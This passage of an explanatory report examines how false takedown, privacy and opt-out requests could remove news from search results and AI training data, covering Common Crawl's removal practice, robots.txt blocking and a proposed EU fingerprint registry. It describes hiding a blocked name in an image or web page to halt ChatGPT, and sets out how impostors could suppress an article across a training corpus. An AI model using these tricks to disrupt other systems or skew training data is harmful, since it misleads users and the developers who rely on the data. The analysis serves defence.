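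Poulson told 404 Media that he discovered the removals by accident, when he searched Google for one of his articles and could not find it even with the exact title in quotation marks. He also noticed that the foundation's article had disappeared. DuckDuckGo and Bing still listed that article at the top of their results, so the problem was with Google and not with the foundation's website. The foundation then found the removal requests in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. It cancelled them and had the article indexed again.

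Google confirmed the abuse on 27 June. It first told the foundation that the problem had affected "only" a tiny fraction of websites, without giving a number. After further questions, it said it had fixed the fault. The fix seems to have worked. On 1 August, two days after the foundation published its account, someone tried the same method against that account and a new article by Poulson, and Google denied both requests.

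Google had received at least one earlier warning about the tool. According to the foundation, Google's search liaison promised in 2023 to look into a public report that people were using the tool to delist pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Remove Outdated Content Tool Remove Competitor Pages?* covers a similar complaint, that anyone could delist a competitor's news article by supplying one word from an old version. Google's representative seemed unconvinced. Jason Kelley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose lawyers had represented Poulson, thought most affected site owners would probably never find out. If he was right, the 30 known requests against three articles are weak evidence of how widely people used the fault.

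### The European right to erasure

European privacy law lets people legitimately get accurate, lawful pages delisted. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person can ask a search engine to omit a page from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, though the page can still appear in searches for other words. The search engine can refuse if the public has a stronger interest in finding the page. In 2022 the court added that someone who alleges inaccuracy must provide the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them to show that the information is manifestly wrong, but need not first win a case against the publisher. Delisting a page this way requires far less of the requester than getting an American libel judgment, and affects fewer searches.

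Regulators want this right to also cover AI training data. Lokke Moerel's article for the IAPP describes guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, and from France's data protection authority, the CNIL. In Moerel's reading, both require developers to keep an opt-out list, which the CNIL calls a "push back" list. People would use it to name websites from which they do not want developers to collect their personal information.

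Moerel objects that such lists go beyond what the law requires. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data only on grounds relating to their particular situation, and a developer can override the objection if it has compelling reasons. Moerel also thinks few people would register, and that developers might treat everyone else's silence as permission.

Lists that required no reasons would also be easy to abuse. Someone could name a newspaper's website to keep its reporting about them out of future models. If the developer dropped every page that mentioned the person's name, the reporting would be removed altogether, but if it deleted only the name, most of the text would stay in the corpus. This is an inference from the design of the lists, and no one has reported such abuse.

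Anonymisation may limit both honest and false requests. Regulators want developers to strip personal details from training data soon after collecting it, and the CNIL accepts that a developer may then be unable to find the data a person asks about. The GDPR does not require developers to keep extra information just to identify people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has suggested keeping traceable records of personal data. Moerel warns that such records would undo some of the anonymisation. They would also make it easier to find the data that a false request targets.

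Moerel would rather have developers block personal information in a model's output than delete it from the training data, because deletion takes effect only after retraining, which generally takes months for a sophisticated model.

### How developers check identity

OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside Europe, which ConductAtlas (2026) archived in March, says the company will not honour a request if it cannot verify the requester's identity. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's online portal typically asks for a government-issued ID or multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone. People can also email OpenAI on someone else's behalf.

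A genuine ID document, such as a passport, links the sender to a legal name, but it does not establish which of several people with that name a news article describes. Multi-factor authentication shows only that the sender controls a particular account or device. That is good evidence for a request to delete the account, but weak evidence that the sender is the person described in an article.

### The names ChatGPT would not say

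In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not complete an answer containing the name "David Mayer". It began to reply, then deleted the text and showed an error message. Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

OpenAI at first said in general terms that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name and that it had fixed the error. These statements did not explain the other five names.

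Journalists disagreed about how much they could infer about why ChatGPT blocked certain names. In *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), Ars Technica traced the filter to Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Ars Technica concluded that complaints about invented claims probably explained the other names. Techdirt considered this speculation in *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written publicly about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted, and Techdirt suspected that OpenAI had responded by blocking his name. But Zittrain, a Harvard professor who helped start Lumen, had made no complaint and did not know why his name was on the list.

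Ars Technica found that the names caused no problem in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the same models. A filter in ChatGPT was therefore stopping the text after a model had produced it, and whatever the models had learned about Hood or Turley was still in their parameters. In Bogen and colleagues' terms, this was suppression, not removal, and OpenAI could reverse it without retraining, as it did for Mayer.

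Even so, this kind of filter lets outsiders interfere with a chatbot. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica pointed out that a site owner could add a blocked name to a page to prevent ChatGPT from reading it. A block requested by one person also affects everyone else who shares the name.

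OpenAI had removed the block on Mayer by 3 December 2024. Entrepreneur then tested the other five names, which still produced errors. In April 2025 the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America was still complaining about Turley's treatment. Under its current removal procedure, OpenAI may act where information is "inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant, or no longer appropriate", which is close to the European test for search results.

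### Proof and detection

The procedures differ in what a requester must supply and in what is left behind for anyone who later suspects a fraud.

| Procedure | What the requester supplies | How others can discover a wrong removal |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice to Google | Signed statement and link to a supposed original | Lumen entry; comparison with the "original" |
| Court order sent to Google | Order signed by a judge, with specific URLs | Lumen entry; court records; search for the defendant |
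| Outdated-content tool | Address of a missing or changed page | Search for the exact title; Search Console |
| European delisting request | Reasons for omitting a page from results for a name | Search for that name |
| Privacy request to OpenAI | Proof of identity and reasons | Questions to ChatGPT about the person |

Removal requests based on court orders require the strongest proof and leave the best evidence. Google generally gives Lumen the requester's name, the reported URLs and the order, unless the order is confidential. Volokh could therefore investigate frauds years later. Users of the outdated-content tool had to prove almost nothing, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation had no name to trace.

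Even if a developer checks identity carefully, it can't publish a privacy request without exposing the person who made it, so outsiders have to notice the request's effects. They noticed in ChatGPT's case because the filter produced a highly visible error. If a developer instead deleted an article from a private training corpus, a later model might give less complete answers about the subject, and users would have no obvious reason to suspect a deletion request.

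## Common Crawl's handling of removal requests

A false request to Common Crawl could affect many AI developers at once, because they build their training corpora from the same archive, while a false request to one developer affects only that developer's models. The online guide *Common Crawl Visibility Checker* cites a 2024 Mozilla audit, which found that developers had used Common Crawl data in some form to train 64% of the LLMs released between 2019 and 2023. Common Crawl says it complies with removal requests sent in good faith, but it does not edit the archive files it has already published.

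### Archive files, index and derived datasets

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes one that ran from 7 to 20 August and came out on 24 August. It contained 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and about a third of the addresses were new to Common Crawl.

Each crawl generally copies a randomly selected subset of a site's pages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Common Crawl (2026) explained in a July post on measuring coverage that the crawler also returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. A news article from 2021 may therefore appear in a crawl from that year and in few or none of the later ones.

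Common Crawl stores the copied pages in WARC files, an archive format that libraries also use. The August crawl filled 100,000 of these files, each a little under a gigabyte when compressed. A separate, much smaller set of index files lists, for each web address, the archive file that holds the page and the page's position in that file. Archivarix's *Common Crawl as an Alternative Data Source for Website Restoration* explains that a user who wants one page can look up its position and download only that fragment.

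Anyone can download the whole crawl in bulk without the index, because Common Crawl also publishes lists of all the archive files. Foppiano, one of its engineers, describes these lists in the notes to the April 2026 crawl. Hiding an address from the index therefore works much like delisting, because the page remains in the files that developers download.

Developers then filter the pages. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* describes two methods. Some keep only pages that resemble a reference collection they consider high quality, which they may have chosen by Reddit upvotes. Others drop every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities.

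A derived dataset is a new set of files with its own copies of text from Common Crawl. Other developers can download it and train on it without going back to Common Crawl. Google built the C4 dataset from a single crawl in 2019. FineWeb draws on at least 96 crawls, and its makers are still adding more. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* counts more than 50 other datasets besides C4, FineWeb and DCLM.

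### What happens to a request

In a November 2025 blog post, *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, wrote that when Common Crawl handles a removal request, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools and indexes (Skrenta, 2025). It does not change the published archive files, because editing them would break their integrity.

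Common Crawl's terms of use allow it to remove any crawled content at any time and for any reason, as News/Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) pointed out. The obstacle to doing so is presumably practical. Cutting a page out of an archive file would shift every later page in that file, and Common Crawl would have to correct the index to match. Doing this across many petabytes of data would be laborious but possible.

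A reported removal may therefore not be a deletion. The Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN sent Common Crawl a formal notice about unlicensed news articles. BREIN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that Common Crawl then made two million Dutch-language articles "inaccessible" and confirmed that it had complied. Skrenta used the same word for hiding addresses from the index, so the articles may still be in the archive files.

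Removing an article from Common Crawl also doesn't remove it from derived datasets. In September 2024, Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* (2024) announced that Common Crawl had stopped crawling some Danish news sites at the organisation's request. But C4 still contained text copied from Common Crawl, and users had downloaded it almost 200,000 times in July and August alone. Common Crawl hosts some derived datasets itself, including one for the chip maker Nvidia, and Skrenta's account of the removal process does not mention them.

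A rights holder who wants the text out of derived datasets has to approach each distributor separately. BREIN did this in the Netherlands, where it first got the largest Dutch-language training dataset taken offline and then, in January 2025, GEITje-7B, a language model trained on that dataset. A second Dutch model followed shortly afterwards. Someone with a false claim could try the same thing, but would have to persuade each distributor in turn.

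### The opt-out registry

Until 2025, outsiders had no direct way to see which sites Common Crawl had stopped crawling after a legal demand. In *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*, Nayak (2025) asked on the organisation's mailing list how to identify missing sites. Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, replied that publishers who had sent legal letters were not directly visible. Another list member added that Common Crawl has saved each crawl's robots.txt files since 2016, so anyone can check when a site began to block the crawler.

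On 17 September 2025, Common Crawl published an opt-out registry, which it described as the full list for every legal request it had received (Common Crawl, 2025). It wanted to alert users of its data, many of whom did not know about the requests. Common Crawl has since marked the announcement as obsolete, but the registry still exists. Skrenta (2026) wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* on 7 June that Common Crawl was continuing to refine and develop the registry.

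Two days later, Press Gazette's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that the registry included the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times, Reuters and Le Monde. A single entry, submitted by the trade association News/Media Alliance, covered more than 900 news websites.

That entry shows that a publisher does not have to send the request itself. The association's April 2026 letter listed domains to add, grouped by publisher, and northjersey.com appears three times. Repeating a domain does no harm, but a reviewer of such a long list could easily miss a domain that belonged to someone else.

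Common Crawl does not appear to publish any procedure for checking that a requester controls the site. In its announcement, it promises to honour "legitimate" requests and gives an email address for them, but does not explain how staff decide which are legitimate. The FAQ explains only how to block the crawler through robots.txt. Common Crawl's *Privacy Policy* (2023) covers visitors to the organisation's own website, not people or publishers whose pages it has copied.

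Common Crawl does publish a way for site owners to check its crawler's identity. Some other crawlers falsely call themselves CCBot, so its *CCBot* page explains how to compare a visitor's network address with CCBot's real addresses.

Staff may check requests privately, and they can easily confirm a letter from a well-known publisher's lawyers, but a small local newspaper would be easier to impersonate. Editing a site's robots.txt file normally requires control of the site, which provides some proof of authority that an email does not. There is no known report of a false entry in the registry.

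The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, asks for more information. Its *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* tells requesters to give the addresses, the period they want excluded and the period during which they controlled the site. Staff then review the request, with no guarantee that they will grant it. The *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form defines control as having held the domain name, the hosting account or the user account that posted the material during the relevant period. The dates matter because domains change hands. Under this definition, someone who buys a defunct newspaper's domain does not gain control over the pages that the newspaper published there.

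### The publishers' dispute

The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its articles, and that November a spokesperson said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance made a similar request in July 2024. In December, Common Crawl's attorney told the alliance that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers received figures of 50%, then 70%, then 80%.

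On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner that contradicted these assurances. According to PPC Land's summary, Reisner found many articles from the Times and the Danish publishers still in the archives. The storage system logs when each file last changed, and no content file appeared to have changed since 2016.

Reisner also found that Common Crawl's public search tool gave misleading results. A search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles. More than 1,000 other domains produced the same false result for several crawls. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

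Skrenta replied the same day and denied that Common Crawl had lied to publishers. He wrote that the search tool was never meant to provide "legal confirmation" of removals, and that nobody at Common Crawl had called the work instantaneous or complete. But he did not dispute that the old files were unchanged, and his explanation implies they would be unchanged. He had also told Reisner, referring to the file format, "You can't delete anything from it."

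The percentages might refer to the share of addresses that Common Crawl had hidden from its index, but the attorney had written about removing content "from the data archive". Reisner asked where the figures came from and got no answer.

The two sides also disagree about paywalls. Reisner reported that many news sites send the full article first and then run code in the reader's browser to check for a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it copies the whole text. Skrenta insists that the crawler does not go behind paywalls. In *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?* (2022), a mailing-list discussion, a contributor described not running such code as one of Common Crawl's precautions. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether copying text this way counts as getting past a paywall.

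The News/Media Alliance took up the publishers' case in a letter on 29 April 2026, saying that some members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier "to no avail". It asked Common Crawl to delete a publisher's articles from the archive promptly on request and to prohibit unauthorised uses, including for AI. It also considered the registry too weak, because Common Crawl only recorded who had asked to be excluded and did not tell users to avoid those publishers' articles.

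In June Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt reports the trade body demanded that Common Crawl immediately stop copying members' protected content and remove what was already in its datasets. According to the letter, Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed that it was complying, then said after long delays that it could not because of the cost of solving technical problems. The trade body's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. They also rejected a registry in principle, because "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

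Common Crawl has continued to publish monthly crawls, and the October 2026 crawl contained 2.16 billion pages, according to its blog. No post title on the blog between the reply to The Atlantic and late November 2026 mentions removals. As an experiment, Common Crawl has also begun to offer parts of the archive through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, so any future deletion would have to cover those copies too.

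### A false request for one newspaper

Suppose someone posing as a regional newspaper's lawyer asks Common Crawl to exclude the newspaper's domain, and staff accept the request on 1 August 2026. The newspaper knows nothing about it. If Common Crawl follows the process Skrenta described, the request would have the following effects.

| Place | Effect on the newspaper's articles |
|---|---|
| Crawls from August 2026 onwards | Nothing collected from the domain |
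| Common Crawl's public search tools | Hidden, possibly for earlier years too |
| Archive files up to July 2026 | Unchanged |
| C4 and other finished datasets | Unchanged |
| FineWeb and other datasets that add new crawls | Older articles stay; nothing new arrives |

The request would not affect an investigation that the newspaper published on 10 July if the crawler copied it during the July crawl, which ended on the 25th. If that crawl missed it, the exclusion would prevent Common Crawl from collecting it later from the newspaper's site. An article published on 3 August could reach the August crawl only through a copy on another site. The request would therefore work better against future reporting than against articles already published. It would also exclude the newspaper's unrelated content, such as recipes and football results, unless the sender named individual pages and Common Crawl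 agreed to exclude only those.

The request would not change any existing model. It would affect a new model only if the developer used crawls from August 2026 or later, and developers often work with older data. Olmo 3, released in 2025, used no crawl later than December 2024. On a similar schedule, the first models without the newspaper's August articles would appear in 2027. Those models could still learn from everything the crawler had collected from the newspaper before the request.

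The damage would be greater if a developer applied the registry to old data, as the Apertus team does with robots.txt opt-outs. The developer would then delete all the newspaper's articles under that domain, including those from years before the false request. Common Crawl's announcement does not require anyone to do this, but the News/Media Alliance wants users to be clearly instructed not to use registered publishers' content without authorisation. Such an instruction would make both honest and false entries more effective.

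The newspaper might discover the fraud. The registry is public, and the newspaper's server logs would show that CCBot had stopped visiting. A search of the latest crawl would be less conclusive, since the crawler samples pages and may skip old ones for months.

Once staff lifted the exclusion, the crawler could collect any article that was still online. But the articles would still be missing from the August crawl if Common Crawl also refused to edit published files to restore them. A developer who used only that crawl would not get the articles, though one who combined many crawls would probably find them in a later one.

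### Permanent archives and honest requests

Because Common Crawl refuses to edit its files, neither an impostor nor the newspaper itself can get the newspaper's older articles removed. The Times and the Danish publishers had real authority over their articles and still could not get them out of the archive.

Campaigners see permanent archives as a protection for journalism. In June 2026, Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026) publicised a petition asking the three publishers to let the Wayback Machine keep archiving their news. According to the petition, an independent archive makes a news outlet "more resilient against pressure to remove stories that threaten the powerful". This argument also applies to Common Crawl to some extent, although its samples are less complete and few readers would look there for a missing article.

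Publishers' obvious objection to the argument is that they did not agree to the archive and that AI companies use it to build products that compete with them. Deleting articles from Common Crawl now would not remove the copies developers have already downloaded, but it would stop new developers from getting the text there. But a wrongful deletion could be permanent. If the newspaper in the example later closed and its website disappeared, Common Crawl might hold one of the few remaining copies of its reporting.

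Common Crawl could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence for deleting old pages than for excluding a site from future crawls. Exclusion is fairly easy to reverse, so a quick check might be enough. Before deleting old pages, Common Crawl could ask for the kind of evidence the Internet Archive requires, including proof that the requester controlled the site when the pages went online. It could also write to the site's published contact address. Most established publishers could easily meet these conditions, while an impostor would need access to the publisher's accounts or documents.

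## Crawler opt-outs and the proposed EU opt-out registry

A publisher can keep its articles out of future crawls without writing to Common Crawl or anyone else. It only has to edit its own robots.txt file, and two lines are enough:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, here Common Crawl's. The second gives the part of the site it may not fetch, and a single slash means the whole site. A publisher withholding only its archive could write `Disallow: /archive/` instead. A crawler that finds no robots.txt file may assume the site sets no limits.

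Publishers who opt their own sites out of AI crawling are not deceiving anyone. Many have done so in the past three years, so their opt-outs offer a baseline for judging how much harm a dishonest opt-out could add.

### Reputable and unreliable news sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of misinformation sites. They took both lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy and political bias. It had rated the reputable sites high for credibility and factual reporting, and had rated the misinformation sites low and classed them as questionable or as sources of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The researchers fetched each file three times from each of seven places around the world, kept the most permissive valid version, and looked for rules against 63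 AI-related crawlers.

| | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on the list | 3,369 | 710 |
| Sites with a working homepage | 3,299 | 672 |
| Sites with a valid robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 |
| Of those, sites that fully block at least one AI crawler | 1,908 (60.0%) | 45 (9.1%) |
| AI crawlers named per site, on average | 15.5 | 0.77 |

The percentages exclude working sites that had no valid file. Counting those sites as open to every crawler lowers the shares to about 58% and 7%, which hardly changes the comparison.

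The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is fairly new. In Internet Archive copies of the files, the share of reputable sites that blocked an AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, to nearly 60% in May 2025. The share of misinformation sites stayed below 10%. Reputable sites also tend to be more popular, and popular sites may have more staff to manage crawlers, so accuracy itself may not explain the difference.

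Some sites also block AI crawlers at the server, regardless of what their robots.txt files allow. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites blocked both of the Anthropic crawler names the researchers tested. Hardly any of those misinformation sites had a matching rule in robots.txt, so misinformation sites are somewhat less open to AI crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest, though still more open than reputable sites.

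### How blocking could tilt a corpus

Suppose a developer has a list of 1,000 news articles, 900 from reputable sites and 100 from misinformation sites. Misinformation makes up 10% of the list. The developer then drops every site that blocks any AI crawler. If each site supplied the same number of articles, the result would be:

- Reputable articles: 900 × 0.400 = 360
- Misinformation articles: 100 × 0.909 ≈ 91
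- Misinformation share: 91 ÷ (360 + 91) ≈ 20%

The share of misinformation doubles even though nobody has published a new false article. The ratio of misinformation to reputable articles rises by a factor of 0.909 ÷ 0.400, or about 2.3, whatever the starting mix. A corpus that began with 1% misinformation would end with about 2.2%.

This example overstates the effect of blocking on most developers, because a site counts towards the 60% if it blocks any one of the 63 crawlers. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites block CCBot, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. With blocking rates of 45% and 5%, misinformation would rise from 10% to about 16% of the articles.

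Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured blocking but not its effect on what models learn. A developer may already hold older copies of the blocked articles, find them on other sites or buy a licence from the publisher. Quality filters may discard many misinformation pages. A corpus could therefore end up with less misinformation than the arithmetic implies, or with none of the predicted tilt.

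The figures suggest that a fraudster would target facts that only two or three sites have reported. Getting ten more reputable sites excluded would add about half a percent to the 1,908 that already block a crawler and would barely change the overall mix, but a false request could have a much larger effect on a fact with so few sources.

Site owners can also use robots.txt to block only some of their pages. A manufacturer could block crawlers from its product-recall notices but not from its advertising. It would have full authority over both, so this would be abuse only in the sense that a valid request had a hidden harmful purpose. News sites seldom block selectively. When a reputable site in the study named an AI crawler, it blocked that crawler from the entire site 98.4% of the time. The researchers did not examine manufacturers or other companies with pages they might prefer to hide.

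### Data strikes

Publishers who block crawlers together to win payment or a policy change are in effect holding a data strike. Their leverage depends on how much useful data they withhold and how easily the developer can replace it. A few recipe sites would have little leverage because recipes are plentiful, but the only newspapers that cover a region's courts would have more.

Strikers have to announce their demands, since a developer can't meet demands it doesn't know about. The developer can then negotiate, buy a licence or train without the data. A fraudster gains nothing by announcing a false request, because the developer and the real owner would reverse it.

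Even an open campaign can exclude sites from training without their owners' consent, for example if a trade association added a non-member's site to a bulk request like the News/Media Alliance's. Strikers could also publicly demand payment while secretly choosing deletions to make a model fail on one subject, which would be an attack disguised as a strike.

### The EU's reservation rule

European law gives some opt-outs legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits *text and data mining* (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of material, on works the user can lawfully access. Article 4(3) lets owners exclude their works from this permission by reserving them. According to a European Commission consultation text included in a response by Open Future (2026), a European digital-policy think tank, owners must do this in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable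 means for works publicly available online.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and honouring these reservations. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, which gives more detail, promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and that they will honour certain other opt-out methods. Knowledgespeak, a news service for the publishing industry, describes these other methods as state-of-the-art, technically implementable and widely adopted by rightsholders.

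The European Commission has not settled which opt-out methods qualify. It wants a list of feasible and broadly accepted methods that developers should respect when they crawl the web, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies. *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) describes a Commission workshop on the subject on 2 June 2026, in which CEPIC took part.

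A legal duty to honour opt-outs gives developers much the same incentive as the US takedown rules give Google. A cautious developer would honour even doubtful opt-outs, because ignoring a valid one risks breaking the law, while honouring a false one means losing only some text.

European courts have not settled how far the rule applies to AI training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November by an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, concerns a case that Like Company brought against Google in Hungary over a chatbot's use of news articles. The adviser considers the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles. The opinion still discusses the mining exception. Anyone who suspected that a false opt-out had removed an article from a corpus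 would also lack evidence of what the model was trained on.

### How the proposed registry would work

Robots.txt applies to a website, so it offers little help to a photographer whose picture appears on fifty sites that other people run. The photographer could add a rights reservation to the picture file, but websites often remove it when they publish a copy.

A registry could identify the work by its content instead. The European Commission ordered a study of this idea in 2025, under a contract estimated at €300,000. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reported on 14 July that the study found an EU-wide registry technically feasible and proposed a pilot before any wider rollout. *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, from Greece's copyright authority OPI, explains that the registry would supplement robots.txt and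 other existing methods rather than replace them.

In the scheme described in *TDM registry*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, a rightsholder would compute a work's fingerprint, record it in the registry and attach an opt-out. A developer who later obtained a copy of the work from anywhere on the web would compute the copy's fingerprint and check it against the registry. If it matched a record with an opt-out, the developer would leave the copy out of training.

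The study favours a fingerprint called the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which became an international standard in 2024. Its parts include one for descriptive information, such as a title if one is available, one derived from the content itself, and one for checking whether the file is intact. Anyone with the file can compute the code using free software.

An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if someone alters one character. The content part of an ISCC is designed to change only slightly, so software can recognise a work after compression, cropping or a minor edit. The software counts the positions at which two codes differ, a number called the *Hamming distance*, and declares a match if

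d(a, b) ≤ t

Here, a is the registered code, b is the code of the developer's copy, d is the distance between them, and t is the largest difference that still counts as a match. In an invented example with codes of only eight digits, a registered article has the code 10110100. A copy with a new headline has the code 10110110, which differs in one position, and an unrelated article has the code 01001101, which differs in six. If t is 2, the developer excludes the edited copy and keeps the unrelated article. A higher t would catch copies with heavier edits but would also produce more false matches.

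Any rightsholder could register works, either one at a time through a form or in bulk. Rightsholders could also change an opt-out later by updating its record, which is hard to do when the opt-out is embedded in files that other people have already copied. The study also describes a second kind of check, in which developers would consult a list of opted-out websites before crawling. This check needs no fingerprints and works much like robots.txt.

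### How one false entry could exclude every copy

The registry's main advantage for rightsholders, that one opt-out covers every copy of a work, would also help an impostor. Duplicates defeat most attempts to remove something from training data. Suppose 40 websites carry the same investigation into a company. Someone who wanted to suppress it with takedown notices would have to persuade 40 hosts, and a crawler could still collect the text from any site that refused. With a fingerprint registry, the same person could copy the article from one site, compute its fingerprint and register a single opt-out. Every developer that checked its data against the registry would then drop all 40 copies.

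Anyone who can read an article can compute its fingerprint, so having the text does not show who wrote it. The registry would not "adjudicate ownership", according to the study as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. The study does cover procedures for redress and disputes, as well as cost scenarios, according to Wolters Kluwer.

Honest users could also register works they do not own. A newspaper that uploaded its whole website might include press releases, public-domain court documents, and agency reports that hundreds of other papers had also published. Developers would then exclude those texts wherever they found them.

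The harm from conflicting entries would depend on how the registry ranked them:

- If any opt-out overrode every other entry, a single false claim would succeed even against a protest from the real author.
- If the newest entry took priority, an impostor could also cancel a real author's opt-out and make the work available for training.
- If the oldest entry took priority, a fraudster could win by registering an article an hour after publication, before a busy newspaper had uploaded that week's work.
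- If an entry took effect only after someone had checked it, false claims would be rarer, but honest creators would wait while developers went on collecting their work.

A dispute procedure also works only if somebody starts a dispute. Authors would have to search the registry for their own works, because the developer's data pipeline would not notify them of a match. Many authors who found a false opt-out might be content to leave it there, since they did not want AI companies to use their work. Users of a future model would have the strongest reason to object, but they would not know that anything was missing. Public documents may have no copyright owner to complain.

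Correcting a false entry would not restore text that a developer had already filtered out of a corpus, unless the developer repeated the check and retrieved the text.

### Meta's Rights Manager

The closest real test of such a registry is Rights Manager, Meta's tool for finding copies of a claimed video across Facebook and Instagram. *Rights Manager API*, Meta's guide for programmers, explains that publishers must apply for access before they can claim the copyright in videos on their Facebook pages and set rules for matching copies. One claim can affect many posts, as one registry entry would.

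In July 2026 TorrentFreak reported that scammers had allegedly found a way to fake the evidence for such claims. According to RightsTech's summary of the report, *Copyright Scammers Weaponized Meta’s Rights Manager with Backdating Exploit* (2026), the scammers claimed other people's videos, took the income and hit the real creators with copyright strikes. A strike is a recorded violation, and an account that collects several may be suspended or deleted.

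Two Indian creators, the financial educator Pushkar Raj Thakur and Neeraj Joshi, described the method in lawsuits at the Delhi High Court. Thyagarajan recounts in *Facebook's edit function misused to backdate posts and claim copyright* that the scammers allegedly started with old Facebook posts containing unrelated photographs or videos. When a creator published a new video on Instagram, the scammers downloaded it and used Facebook's "Edit Post" to put it into one of the old posts, which still displayed its original date. The scammers therefore seemed to have published the video first, and they used the post to claim ownership through Rights Manager.

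People who sent false copyright notices to Google had to post a backdated copy on their own websites. In the Delhi cases, Facebook itself displayed the false date, which probably made that date more convincing.

On 9 July, the court in Joshi's lawsuit recorded Meta's undertaking to investigate and to preserve Joshi's account unless it had already been permanently disabled. The court also gave Meta three weeks to hand over subscriber details and internet addresses that might identify the people behind the strikes.

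SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, reports in *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026) that several creators had asked it for help after scammers demanded money to stop filing strikes. Srivastava's *Delhi High Court seeks response from Centre, Meta on PIL alleging misuse* describes a public-interest petition that alleges similar extortion. The comedian Pulkit Mani also sued over strikes by unknown people, and Meta said it had restored two of his videos, according to webindia123's *Delhi High Court issues summons in Pulkit Manis suit over copyright strikes* (2026).

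Judges have criticised Meta at these hearings. Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC asks Meta to explain its access policy* (2026) reported that in August Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani asked why not everyone had access to Rights Manager and compared Meta's policy to "giving the key to the robber". Srivastava's *Delhi High Court quizzes Meta over Instagram feature being misused* reported that the court told Meta's lawyer at a hearing, "You are allowing manipulation." These remarks are not findings, and the creators' account of the method is still an allegation.

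If the allegations are true, false claims got through Rights Manager even though Meta screened applicants before giving them access. That would be a bad sign for a registry that any rightsholder could join. The weakness was in the evidence of who had a work first. A registry could keep a date that nobody can edit, but that date would show only when somebody registered a work, not who made it.

Victims of Rights Manager abuse found out about it because they received strikes, lost income or heard from a blackmailer, and some went to court. An author whose article was dropped from a training corpus would see no such sign. However, a false registry entry would be less immediately profitable, since it could not divert advertising income or shut down a rival's account. Fraudsters might therefore ignore the registry unless they wanted to influence AI models.

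A related American lawsuit shows that a matching name is weak evidence of ownership. Six copyright notices against a seller of dog-breed photo books listed the seller's own brand, "The dog book", as the rightsholder, and Meta acted on them. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* reports the seller's allegation that a hired contractor sent the notices. The contractor then offered to withdraw the strikes if the seller took its pages offline for 30 hours, long enough to collect payment from the client. No court has tested these claims either. The notices were ordinary takedown requests made outside Rights Manager, but a registry that compared only the claimant's stated name with the name on the work would have accepted the same false claim.

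### Objections from developers and rightsholders

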